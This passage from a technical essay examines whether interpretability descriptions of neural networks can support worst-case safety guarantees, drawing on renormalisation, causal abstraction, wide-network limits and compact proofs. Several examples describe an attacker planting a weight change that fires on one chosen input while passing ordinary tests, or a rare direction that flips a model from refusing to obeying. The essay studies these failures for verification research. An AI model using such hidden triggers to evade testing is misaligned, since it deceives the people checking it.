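Suppose the description keeps the observable below 1 and the specification requires it to stay below 5. With random signs, the probability that the observable reaches 3 is less than 1 in 100 million. The worst-case limit is 11, which is too high to show that the specification is met.

The probabilistic reading fails when an adversary can choose the signs. Only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sign patterns give a shift above 2, but that is still more than 10²⁹⁰ patterns. Random search would take billions of attempts to find one, but someone who can read the weights and control the signs can get the full shift of 10 by setting each sign to match its weight. An attacker who sets only 200 of the signs this way, and leaves the other 800 random, still gets a shift above 2 about half the time.

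The calculation can also fail without an adversary. If every pair of signs has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 1.05, because almost 500,000 pairs each add a little to the variance. A network computes all its activations from the same input, so small correlations between them are unsurprising.

In a discussion under *Renormalization Redux*, one of its authors recommends modelling the gap between a network and its interpretation as approximately Gaussian noise, rather than considering only the gap's size. This would capture correlations like the ones above, but it assumes that the gap has no other regularities. The same author suggests treating a few important circuits individually and only the rest as statistical background, much as a physicist can model the impurities nearest to a point in a metal one by one and average over distant ones. That seems more realistic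 than treating everything outside the description as noise, but the result still describes only typical behaviour.

The strict bound of 10 may be too pessimistic, because perhaps no input in S makes all the signs positive. The smallest valid e is the largest shift that any input in S produces. Calculating it requires analyzing how the signs depend on the input, and this kind of problem is hard for verifiers in large models.

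### How neglected detail can return

In this example, the neglected directions directly affect the observable. In a deep network, perturbations along most directions first pass through later layers, where they can affect the directions that the description keeps.

If a later layer only multiplies by weights, the weights show exactly how much each neglected direction adds to each retained one. With a ReLU, the amount also depends on the input. Suppose a later layer updates a retained variable c to

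c′ = c + 50 · ReLU(r − 2),

where r is the shift from the 1,000 directions. As long as r is at most 2, the neglected directions have no effect on c′. If an attacker raises r to 10, c′ increases by 400. With random signs, r exceeds 2 less than once in 100 million inputs, so a researcher who tested a million ordinary texts would almost certainly find that the neglected directions had no effect on c′ at all.

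Attention layers can also amplify a small neglected number by multiplying it by a large retained one. A proof of separation of scales therefore has to track a perturbation through every layer between the neglected directions and the observable, not just show that the neglected part is small where the description drops it.

Greenspan and colleagues list four reasons why discarding detail might change an observable. One is that the scheme may use the wrong scale. For example, ranking features by how much text they cover would put a password near the bottom, even if the model's behaviour depends on it. Another is that the cutoff may be at the wrong resolution. For example, a description might have a single feature for scientists when the model treats Einstein and Turing differently.

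Third, the measure of relevance may not match what the computation depends on. For example, a direction whose value is 1 on one prompt in a million and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.000001, a hundredth of the variance of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A method that keeps the directions with the most variance would keep the noise first, even if the rare direction switched the model from refusing a request to obeying it.

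The last reason is a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, a physics term for one that shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect at large scales. In a standard simplified theory of magnets, the magnetisation m settles where the energy −m² + um⁴ is lowest, which is at m = 1/√(2u). In more than four dimensions, which no real magnet has, the coupling u shrinks under coarse-graining, but it can't be dropped because m grows as u shrinks. The magnetisation is about 7 when u is 0.01 and about 71 when u is 0.0001, and if u is zero the energy has no lowest point.

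In a network, layer normalisation can have a similar effect. If its input is the pair (r, −r) with r positive, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is r, so the output is (1, −1) however small r is. In practice, a small constant in the denominator limits this. Greenspan and colleagues take such features as a reason to choose observables carefully, because a feature that hardly affects one observable may determine another.

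### Causal abstraction

Renormalisation is not the only way to define a correct simplification. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose a definition based on interventions, in which a researcher sets part of a system to a chosen value and observes what changes. Let L be the network and H the simpler model. One function, τ, translates states of L into states of H, and another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

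τ(the state of L after i) = the state of H after ω(i).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model.

This can be stricter than agreement on ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues use a small network with two positive inputs as an example:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/2.

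The output is always the larger input. An obvious description is that the network first computes which input is larger and then copies it. This description predicts the output perfectly, so e = 0.

If we run the network on the inputs 5 and 3 but replace y₁ and y₂ with 0 and 6, their values for the inputs 1 and 7, the network outputs (0 + 6 + 8)/2 = 7. The corresponding intervention on the description changes its decision to "the second input is larger", so it copies the second input, 3. The description fails because y₁ and y₂ also encode how far apart the inputs are. A description that keeps the size of the difference, d, and outputs (d + x₁ + x₂)/2 matches the network's output of 7.

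The first description would have been good enough for bounding the network's output over ordinary inputs. Its failure matters when predicting what happens if part of the network changes. Separation of scales is a claim about perturbations inside the network, so it is closer to causal abstraction than to agreement on outputs alone. Greenspan and colleagues note the resemblance and hope to add an explicit scale and quantitative bounds.

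Swaps like the one above are called interchange interventions, and interpretability researchers often report the share of them on which the network and the description give the same output. Geiger and colleagues treat this share as one of many measures of approximate abstraction. It is an average, so a score of 99.9% still allows complete failure on one swap in a thousand. Another of their examples is a model that rounds whole numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. Its answer differs from the true sum, also rounded down, by 10 whenever the last digits add up to at least ten. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5, but anyone who can choose the numbers can make the error 10 every time.

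Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define a worst-case version, in which H is an approximate abstraction if the distance between the two sides of the equation is at most α for every allowed intervention and background condition. If the distance covers the observable and the interventions include setting the network's input to anything in S, then α can serve as e in premise 2. They also define weaker versions, which use the average distance or the probability of a large distance. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) likewise allows different ways of combining errors across environments and interventions, so a stated abstraction error is hard to interpret without knowing how the individual errors were combined.

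Beckers and colleagues also prove a bound on how much errors in the fine detail affect the coarse description. Suppose H is an exact abstraction of an idealised system, and the real system differs from the idealised one by at most α. Then H describes the real system to within kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation τ multiplies the difference between the two systems. In the example with 1,000 directions, leaving them out changes each contribution by at most 0.01, and adding up the contributions can multiply this by 1,000, which again gives a worst-case shift of 10.

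The weaker versions exist because worst cases are often irrelevant in science. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Someone could in principle reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest of the room, and predictions based on the average would then be badly wrong. A heater with a fan almost never does this, so they weight each detailed way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. This weighting is sensible for heaters, but someone attacking a language model can choose every word of the prompt, and would use one as improbable as the superheated corner if it got the model to answer.

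## Where has it been proved that fine detail can be ignored?

In physics, the best-known theorem that justifies ignoring fine detail is the decoupling theorem, which Appelquist and Carazzone published in 1975. It concerns theories with some light particles and a heavy one of mass M. At energies far below M, the light particles behave almost as if the heavy one did not exist, and the difference shrinks as a power of the energy divided by M.

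### Heavy particles at low energies

When two light particles interact by exchanging a heavy one, the strength of the interaction contains the factor

1/(p² + M²) = (1/M²) · (1 − p²/M² + p⁴/M⁴ − …),

where p is the momentum that passes between them. If p is a tenth of M, the first term alone is accurate to about 1%, and the first two terms to about 0.01%. A physicist can therefore replace the heavy particle with a constant, 1/M², and add corrections if necessary. If p is larger than M, the series diverges and extra terms make the answer worse.

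The replacement works because the interaction is local. The force from a heavy particle fades over a distance of about 1/M, so an experiment that can't resolve such distances can't distinguish it from a force that acts only on contact. Each further term in the series describes how the light particles' fields vary around the point of contact. Locality and symmetry allow only a limited number of such terms at each level of accuracy. Kim shows how to calculate these terms to any chosen power of 1/M² for a theory of two particles in *A Renormalization Group Flow Approach to Decoupling and Irrelevant Operators*.

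The heavy particle does shift the masses and interaction strengths of the light particles. The theorem accounts for this by comparing the full theory with a light-particle theory whose constants have been adjusted. Physicists measure the adjusted constants directly, so they don't need to know how much of each comes from the heavy particle. A description of a neural network could be corrected in the same way. If the neglected directions raise a risk score by 0.3 on average, adding 0.3 to the description's prediction leaves only the variation around that average to bound.

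Ball and Thorne (1994), in *The Decoupling Theorem in Effective Scalar Field Theory*, prove a version of the decoupling theorem for one light particle of mass m and one heavy particle of mass M. They compare the full theory with one that omits the heavy particle, and follow both as the cutoff falls from M towards zero. A few couplings could amplify a small initial difference between the theories, so they set those couplings equal at low energies by definition. They prove that all the other couplings differ between the two theories, in suitable units, by at most m/M times a polynomial in the logarithm of M/m.

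Their proof holds order by order in perturbation theory, meaning that it bounds the error in every coefficient when a prediction is written as a power series in the interaction strengths. This doesn't bound the error in the sum of the series, which may not exist. For example, the terms n!·0.1ⁿ shrink to about 0.0004 at n = 10 but then grow to about 265 at n = 30. Physicists expect the series in many realistic theories to behave like this, and in practice they add the first few terms and compare the result with experiments.

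The word "theorem" has also been used for arguments that differ in rigor. *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) warns students not to expect a mathematician's proof of decoupling. According to Ball and Thorne, rigorous proofs came some time after the original argument. *A decoupling theorem for the BPHZL-scheme* (1996) later extended the rigorous proofs to theories with massless particles.

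Some theories break the theorem's conditions. *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* lists three: the theory must be renormalisable, with no spontaneous symmetry breaking and no chiral fermions (particles whose left-handed and right-handed versions interact differently). The theorem can fail under symmetry breaking because a particle can then get its mass from its interaction with a background field. If the interaction has strength g and the field has strength v, the mass is M = gv. Making the particle ten times heavier by raising g also makes its interaction ten times stronger, so g/M stays at 1/v and an effect proportional to it does not shrink.

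Neural networks have a similar problem. For any number z, 10·ReLU(z/10) = ReLU(z), so one can make an activation ten times smaller and the weights applied to it ten times larger without changing the network's output. A small activation is therefore not evidence of a small effect. The method of calculation matters even in physics. *Effective Field Theories* explains that heavy particles don't decouple in a common method that leaves out masses when calculating how couplings change, so physicists have to remove those particles by hand.

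### Rows and grids of spins

Mathematicians have proved results without a perturbation series for simpler systems, such as the row of spins in the previous section. When only neighbouring spins interact, coarse-graining can be exact. Nelson and Fisher (1975) worked out a range of exact schemes for such rows in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems* and compared them with the known thermodynamics.

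Exact results are harder to obtain when distant spins also interact. Dobrushin (1974), in *Analyticity of the correlation functions for one-dimensional classical systems*, proved that when the interaction in a one-dimensional system decays as a power of distance, the correlations depend analytically on the interaction, so changing it gradually never makes them jump. Cassandro and Olivieri (1981), in *Renormalization group and analyticity in one dimension*, later proved Dobrushin's theorem using renormalisation.

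The decay has to be fast enough. Suppose we cut the row at some point and add up the strength of all interactions across the cut. Exactly r pairs of spins at distance r lie on opposite sides. If a pair at distance r interacts with strength 1/r³, the total is

1 · 1 + 2 · 1/2³ + 3 · 1/3³ + … = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64,

however long the row is. One half of the row can therefore influence the other only by a limited amount. If the strength is 1/r² instead, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and mathematicians have proved that such a row can jump between phases. Locality doesn't require that distant spins have no interaction, but their combined influence has to stay bounded.

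In a two-dimensional grid, the total strength of the interactions across a cut grows with the length of the cut, and at low temperatures spins can align over any distance. Coarse-graining can then fail. Mathematicians have proved that after some standard ways of removing spins from a grid, no interaction that fades fast enough with distance describes the spins that remain. This failure comes from patterns that almost never occur. For example, if the remaining spins alternate between up and down, their pulls on the removed spins can cancel. The removed spins can then align with each other over long distances and carry influence between distant parts of the grid.

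This behaviour is known not to occur if, roughly, the removed spins have only short-range correlations for every possible pattern of the remaining spins, with the same bounds on those correlations for all patterns. This condition resembles the strict version of separation of scales more than the probabilistic one. For real magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetisation, physicists usually don't have such a proof. They drop terms they expect to be small, and trust the method because its predictions agree with measurements and simulations.

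### Very wide random networks

The clearest theorems of this kind about neural networks concern networks with random weights and very wide layers. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) · (v₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + vₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x)),

where all the weights are independent random draws with mean zero. For a fixed input x, f(x) is a sum of n independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian when n is large. The outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian in the same way. A random function with this property for every finite list of inputs is called a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, then its covariances K(x, x′), which record how the outputs for x and x′ vary together, determine its whole distribution.

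*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) credits Neal's work in the 1990s with the first proof for one hidden layer. Later proofs cover deeper networks and weights that are not Gaussian. As a network gets wider, the detailed distribution of the weights after the first layer stops mattering. For example, if those weights are all +1 or −1 at random, the limit is the same as for Gaussian weights with the same variance. The distribution of the first layer's weights can still affect the limit, because each neuron in that layer adds up only a fixed number of inputs.

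For deep networks with Gaussian weights, one can calculate the covariances layer by layer:

K_next(x, x′) = C_b + C_W · E[σ(u)·σ(u′)].

Here σ is the non-linear function, u and u′ are Gaussian variables with the previous layer's covariances, E is an average, and C_b and C_W set the variances of the constants and weights. With a thousand neurons per layer, this formula replaces about a million weights in each layer with one average for each pair of inputs.

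How far is a network of finite width from its limit? Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first explicit rates for deep networks. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square gap that one can achieve by pairing draws from the two distributions. For any fixed, finite set of inputs, it is at most

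C · √(number of outputs) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂ + …),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. With one output and three hidden layers of width 10,000, the bound is 0.03·C. If one of those layers has a width of only 100, the bound rises to 0.12·C, because the narrowest layer contributes the most. The constant C depends on the inputs, the non-linear function and the depth, but not on the widths.

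*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) proved convergence rates for cases ranging from a single input to a whole function. *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights* (Trevisan, 2023) improved the rate for finite sets of inputs in the Wasserstein distance, given a condition on the limiting covariances. For illustration, the table sets every constant in these rates to 1. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the results use different measures of distance.

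| Result | What the bound covers | Error at width n | Error at n = 10,000 | Width for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | One input | 1/n | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Trevisan | A finite set of inputs | 1/n | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Favaro and colleagues | A finite set of inputs | 1/√n | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Favaro and colleagues | A whole function on a bounded region | 1/n^(1/8) | 0.32 | 10¹⁶ |

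The result in the last row is closest to what a safety guarantee needs. For smooth non-linear functions, Favaro and colleagues bound a distance based on the largest gap anywhere in the region. This resembles premise 2 of a conditional bound, which limits the gap between the network and its description on every input. But the Gaussian process is random, so the result is a guarantee over random draws of the weights. The bound also shrinks so slowly with width that no realistic width would make it small unless the constant were tiny.

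Even the fast rate for one input doesn't help much with rare failures. Favaro and colleagues bound how much the probability of any event can differ between the network and its Gaussian limit in that case. If the limit gives a harmful output a probability of one in a billion, an error of 0.0001 still allows the network's actual probability to be about one in 10,000. They also prove that any bound covering all events must allow an error of order 1/n. A separate argument about the tail could give a tighter bound for a particular rare event.

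### Depth compared with width

Most of these bounds hold the depth fixed while the width grows. A simple calculation shows why depth matters. Take a ReLU network with L hidden layers of n neurons each, C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, and fix one input. Each hidden layer multiplies the variance of the numbers in the next layer by a random factor,

(2/n) · (ReLU(g₁)² + … + ReLU(gₙ)²),

where the g's are independent standard Gaussian variables. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n, and the factors of different layers are independent. The average fourth power of the output, divided by the square of its variance, is therefore

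3 · (1 + 5/n)^L ≈ 3 · exp(5L/n).

For a Gaussian variable, the ratio is 3. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons it is 3.15, so the output is close to Gaussian. For 100 layers of 100 neurons it is about 394, because a few draws of the weights give enormous outputs. How far the output is from Gaussian depends mainly on the network's depth divided by its width.

In their book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin build a theory of finite networks by treating L/n as small and calculating the leading corrections to the infinite-width limit. In the example above, the first correction gives 3·(1 + 5L/n), which is accurate for the first network but gives 18 instead of 394 for the second. Their theory is a calculation in the style of physics, so it has no general bound on the terms it leaves out.

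The theorems that let depth grow are more restrictive. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves explicit bounds for weights that need not be Gaussian, which imply that a network of width n still approaches its Gaussian limit if its depth L grows no faster than the cube root of log n. Doubling the depth under this rule requires raising the width to the eighth power, for example from 1,000 to 10²⁴. Celli accepts that the rule is stricter than necessary, and obtains errors of order L/n in some special cases, including ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and a single input.

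Proof techniques make a large difference to these bounds. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* also covers general weights, but the exponent in its rate shrinks by a factor of six with each additional hidden layer. With four hidden layers and a width of a million, the rate is about 0.99, so the bound has barely decreased. The actual networks may be much closer to Gaussian than the bound guarantees.

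### Networks after training

Theorists can follow wide networks through training in one special case, where the width is infinite, the learning rate is small and the loss is the squared error. Training the network then has the same effect as training its linear approximation around the initial weights, and a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, determines how the outputs change. For networks with one hidden layer, *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) extends the finite-width bounds to trained weights.

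The linear approximation can't learn new features. It only recombines those that the random weights already provide, which is why Favaro and colleagues think this limit is too rigid to describe realistic networks. The features and circuits that interpretability researchers look for mostly come from training, so a theory without feature learning leaves out the structure that an effective description is supposed to capture.

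Theories of feature learning mostly consist of calculations rather than proofs. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods from statistical physics that predict averages over many possible trained networks. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), Coppola, Helias and Ringel apply renormalisation to weakly non-linear networks trained on data whose variances follow a power law. They calculate which changes to the model remain relevant to its learning curve (its error as a function of the amount of data) and which become irrelevant. This is probably the nearest existing work to the renormalisation that Greenspan and colleagues want, but it calculates average error rather than proving anything about one network's worst input.

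Many theorists don't regard this as a shortcoming. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and find that it favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. They hope the theory will eventually provide foundations for AI safety, but they expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. That limitation is acceptable for predicting a large model's loss, but the special cases may be the ones that matter for safety.

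### From random networks to one trained network

A small example shows how a theorem about random networks can be true and still fail to protect a particular one. Let the last layer of a network compute

f = (v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ)/√n,

with n = 10,000, where each weight v is +1 or −1 at random and each activation a is also +1 or −1, depending on the input. Over random weights, the output for any fixed input is approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

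Now suppose someone picks one input and moves every weight by 0.1 in the direction of its activation on that input. The output rises by 0.1 · 10,000/100 = 10. The probability that randomly drawn weights would produce an output of 10 is below one in 10²¹. The output typically changes by about 0.1 on an input whose activations are unrelated to those of the chosen input, so the change would barely show up in ordinary tests. Training with gradients does something similar, because it moves all the weights together in whichever direction reduces the loss.

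The weights are no longer independent, as the argument assumed. Before the change, the contributions of different neurons mostly cancelled, which the central limit theorem depends on, but afterwards thousands of small contributions add up on the chosen input.

The theorems about finite sets also assume that the **inputs are chosen in advance**, before the weights are drawn, but an attacker may choose an input after reading the weights. As with the thousand neglected directions, the worst case is an input that matches every sign, which here would give an output of 100. Enlarging the set doesn't solve this. In one of Favaro and colleagues' bounds, the constant can grow as the number of inputs to the power 65/24, so ten times as many inputs can make the bound about 500 times worse. They regard this exponent as an artefact of their method, but a list of everything an attacker might write would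 still be extremely long.

Networks also lack the **locality** of physical systems. In the row of spins, influence fades with distance, so the total influence across a cut stays bounded. In a transformer, an attention layer lets any earlier token directly affect a later one, so a password in the first line of a long prompt can determine the last word of the answer. Greenspan and colleagues suggest other notions of closeness, such as similarity between the network's internal representations. They warn that if the chosen notion doesn't match how the network's parts are connected, coarse-graining could produce a cryptic description in which everything affects everything else.

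The decoupling theorem also requires a **gap between scales**, since its error bound is small only when m is much smaller than M. A network may have no such gap. For example, if the variances of 10,000 directions in its activations are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a description that keeps the top 100 leaves out 47% of the total variance, and the largest direction it drops has 99% of the variance of the smallest one it keeps. Greenspan and colleagues point to some evidence of gaps in networks, including directions with very low variance. But a direction with low variance can still have a large effect, as the earlier example of a rare direction showed.

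Greenspan and colleagues hope that the framework will at least help researchers diagnose when a description is safe to use, though they don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense of physics. Partial theorems can help with this diagnosis by identifying regimes in which bounds hold. For instance, a network much wider than it is deep starts training close to a known Gaussian process, and researchers can measure how far training moves it.

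In the example above, this measurement also gives a worst-case guarantee. Suppose that training changes only the last layer, and let d be the Euclidean distance that its weights move. Since every activation is +1 or −1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the output can't change by more than d on any input. If d is 0.05, for example, training changes the output by at most 0.05, even on an input chosen by an attacker. This bound holds for the actual weights and doesn't assume that they are independent. The planted change has d = 10, which is exactly how much it raised the output on its chosen input.

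Basteri and Trevisan point out that training only the last layer of a random network can work well, and it is very fast. But the bound limits only the change from the initial network, whose outputs still need a guarantee. It also becomes loose when training has to change the outputs a lot. In addition, developers of large language models train every layer, so a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can grow on the way.

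## Can a reverse-engineered algorithm be turned into a proof?

For some very small trained networks, researchers have proved bounds that don't depend on an untested description. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out which algorithm a network had learned and used this effective description to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The proof also bounds the effect of everything the algorithm leaves out, so the guarantee applies to the actual weights.

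### A network that finds the largest number

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, a task called Max-of-K (here K = 4). It is a transformer with one attention head and none of the ReLU layers or layer normalisation that language models use. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. On average, the copies answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

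The network calculates a score for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score. One circuit determines how much attention each input number gets, and another determines how each number changes the scores when it is attended to. The last number in the sequence also has a small effect on the scores that bypasses the attention head.

The first circuit gives more attention to larger numbers. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 10, 50, 20, 47, the 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 47, and about 98% of the total.

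The second circuit copies, so when the model attends to a number, it mostly raises that number's score as the answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Accuracy averaged 99.93% when Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention.

This explanation of the network is convincing, but it leaves out several small terms, and a proof has to show that together they don't make the network's answer wrong.

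### What counts as a compact proof

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes the weights of any network of this design and returns a number, and the argument proves that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short and has to be written only once, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the computation the program needs.

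A program can always prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy by returning 0%, or find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input. If the network is almost always right, running it on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least about 50%. None of these proofs requires any understanding of the network. A compact proof has to do better by giving a reason why the network is also right on inputs that the program never tested.

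Gross told Filan that the programs are written in ordinary machine-learning code and the arguments are written on paper, though a proof assistant (software that checks each logical step) could handle both. The proofs also treat the computer's arithmetic as exact, so a complete guarantee would still need a bound on rounding errors.

### Three proofs of the same fact

The table gives the approximate amount of computation each of three proofs requires and the accuracy it establishes, averaged over the 151 networks. Here v is the number of values each input can take, which is 64.

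| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Growth with v | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | v⁵ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | v³ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | v² | 70.2% |

**Brute force** runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences and uses no knowledge of how it works.

**The cubic proof** uses the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average of the input numbers' contributions. An average can't be worse than its worst term, but this alone guarantees only 0% accuracy, because in the worst case the largest number would get no attention. Gross and colleagues therefore prove a sharper version that uses the attention scores the weights actually produce.

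In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. The theorem lets the program check simpler sequences that also contain 50, end in 20, and use at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and the other number. The program calculates the circuits' effects once, stores them in tables and looks them up for each case. It also uses the worst possible order of the numbers, which is one reason the accuracy it proves is lower than the true accuracy.

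**The sub-cubic proof** can't check all those triples, so it considers only two numbers at a time and assumes the worst about the third. This fails if the third number is too close to the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, full attention on the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every wrong one. A smaller number that gets the same attention can typically shift the scores toward a wrong answer by about 43 points. If it is just one below the largest number, it gets about 0.3 times as much attention and can still shift them by 13 points. If it is three below, it can shift them by only 1.1 points.

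The program therefore requires a minimum gap, usually from 1 to 5, between the largest number and the others, and counts every sequence with a smaller gap as a failure. In this network, about 7% of sequences fail for this reason. Someone has to find suitable minimum gaps first, and the simplest search takes longer than brute force, but only the time to check them counts towards the proof's length.

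Another, more important trick reduces the error from bounding terms separately. Suppose one term is y plus a small amount and another is −y plus a small amount, with y anywhere between −10 and 10. Their sum is always close to 0, but adding their separate minimums gives about −20. Intervals lose information in the same way. The program can avoid most of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof establishes an accuracy of only 34.9%.

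These limits are stronger than ordinary accuracy figures because each proof counts sequences on which the network is provably right. For a typical network, the cubic proof gives a worst-case guarantee for about 16 million sequences. It leaves out about 790,000, although the network fails on only about 13,000.

The savings grow quickly with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force for sequences of 20 numbers would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 10²¹ times as many as training GPT-3, so Gross's comparison in the interview with training GPT-4 was a huge understatement. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and establishes an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%. This is the best evidence that understanding a network can make an otherwise infeasible proof easy, though the task is extremely simple.

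### Does a shorter proof show more understanding?

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations of them. The grade depends on how much computation an explanation saves and how much accuracy can still be proved with it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, whichever method produced it.

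To test this idea, Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. For each strategy, they counted the numbers someone would still need to look up to know the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation behind the proof was correct. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. Brute force explains nothing, so it leaves 64 answer scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs leave roughly 4,000 to 8,000. Strategies that left less unexplained generally gave shorter proofs.

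The shorter proofs also guaranteed lower accuracy. Across all strategies, proofs that used more understanding of the network gave weaker bounds, because a shorter proof has to discard more detail, and discarding detail weakens the bound when the explanation is imperfect. Among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations give better bounds. For example, some sub-cubic proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. These proofs give better bounds for networks where that direction is more dominant.

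However, this relationship is not very strong. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the dominance of the size direction accounts for 41% of the variation in proved accuracy between networks. With longer sequences or more possible numbers, it accounts for 22% to 42%.

Proof length can also miss things that people would consider part of understanding. Gross and colleagues saw that attention rises almost linearly with the size of the number, but their proof didn't need this. They therefore don't expect a system that searches only for compact proofs to report it. They also admit that the proofs didn't teach them anything fundamentally new about the network.

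### Structureless noise

The main obstacle appears when researchers try to reduce the computation a proof needs for the attention calculation. The network's attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The table is the product of four smaller matrices, two that represent the input numbers and two that belong to the attention head.

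Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns of decreasing strength. In the closely studied network, the table's strongest pattern has a strength of about 7,440, and the next just under 15. The strongest pattern is the tendency to attend to larger numbers, so the description is extremely accurate.

But finding this out by multiplying the four matrices takes more computation as they get bigger. A proof can use less computation by keeping the one or two strongest patterns in each matrix, calculating their effect exactly, and bounding the product of the four leftovers, which look like random noise. The table shows how far the leftovers could shift the difference between two attention scores in the same row, according to several methods.

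| Method | Limit on the shift |
|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply the leftovers, then use the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each leftover can stretch a vector, then multiply these limits | 43 |
| Pass a limit on row differences from one leftover to the next | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the leftovers (the square root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

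On the scale of this table, each step up in the input number raises the attention score by about 7, so an actual shift of at most 1.85 is almost harmless. With a limit of 43, the proof can't establish which of two numbers gets more attention if they are less than about six steps apart. The scores for 0 and 63 differ by about 440, so with a limit of 2,732 the proof can't even rule out that the network gives more attention to 0 than to 63, and the bound is vacuous.

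The third method shows where the loss occurs. The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 31. Converting this into a difference between two scores multiplies it by √2, which gives the limit of 43. The product could reach 31 only if each matrix output exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. These directions hardly line up, and the product never stretches a vector by a factor of more than 7.6. But the only way Gross and colleagues know to establish this is to multiply the matrices, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid. They call such errors structureless because they know of no pattern that would give a shorter argument.

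A more careful method lowers the limit to 5.7 without multiplying all four leftovers together, and a proof of this kind establishes 78% accuracy for this network. The method behind the limit of 97 needs the least computation as the network grows, but combined with a similar shortcut for the direct path, it proves only 29% accuracy. These shortcuts don't save much computation for networks this small, since all the versions take about two to four million operations. The advantage would appear only with larger matrices.

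The leftovers probably contain some structure that nobody has identified. When Gross and colleagues replaced them with random numbers from a similar distribution, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The structure makes the true error slightly larger here, so it doesn't explain why the error is so much smaller than the limits that take little compute to calculate.

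This problem is probably much worse in deep networks. In the example, the third method overstates the error by a factor of about 23. If the same thing happened in each of ten layers and the factors multiplied, the final bound would be about 40 trillion times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up, and suggest that heuristic estimates of the typical case might have to replace worst-case bounds.

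### Modular addition as numerical integration

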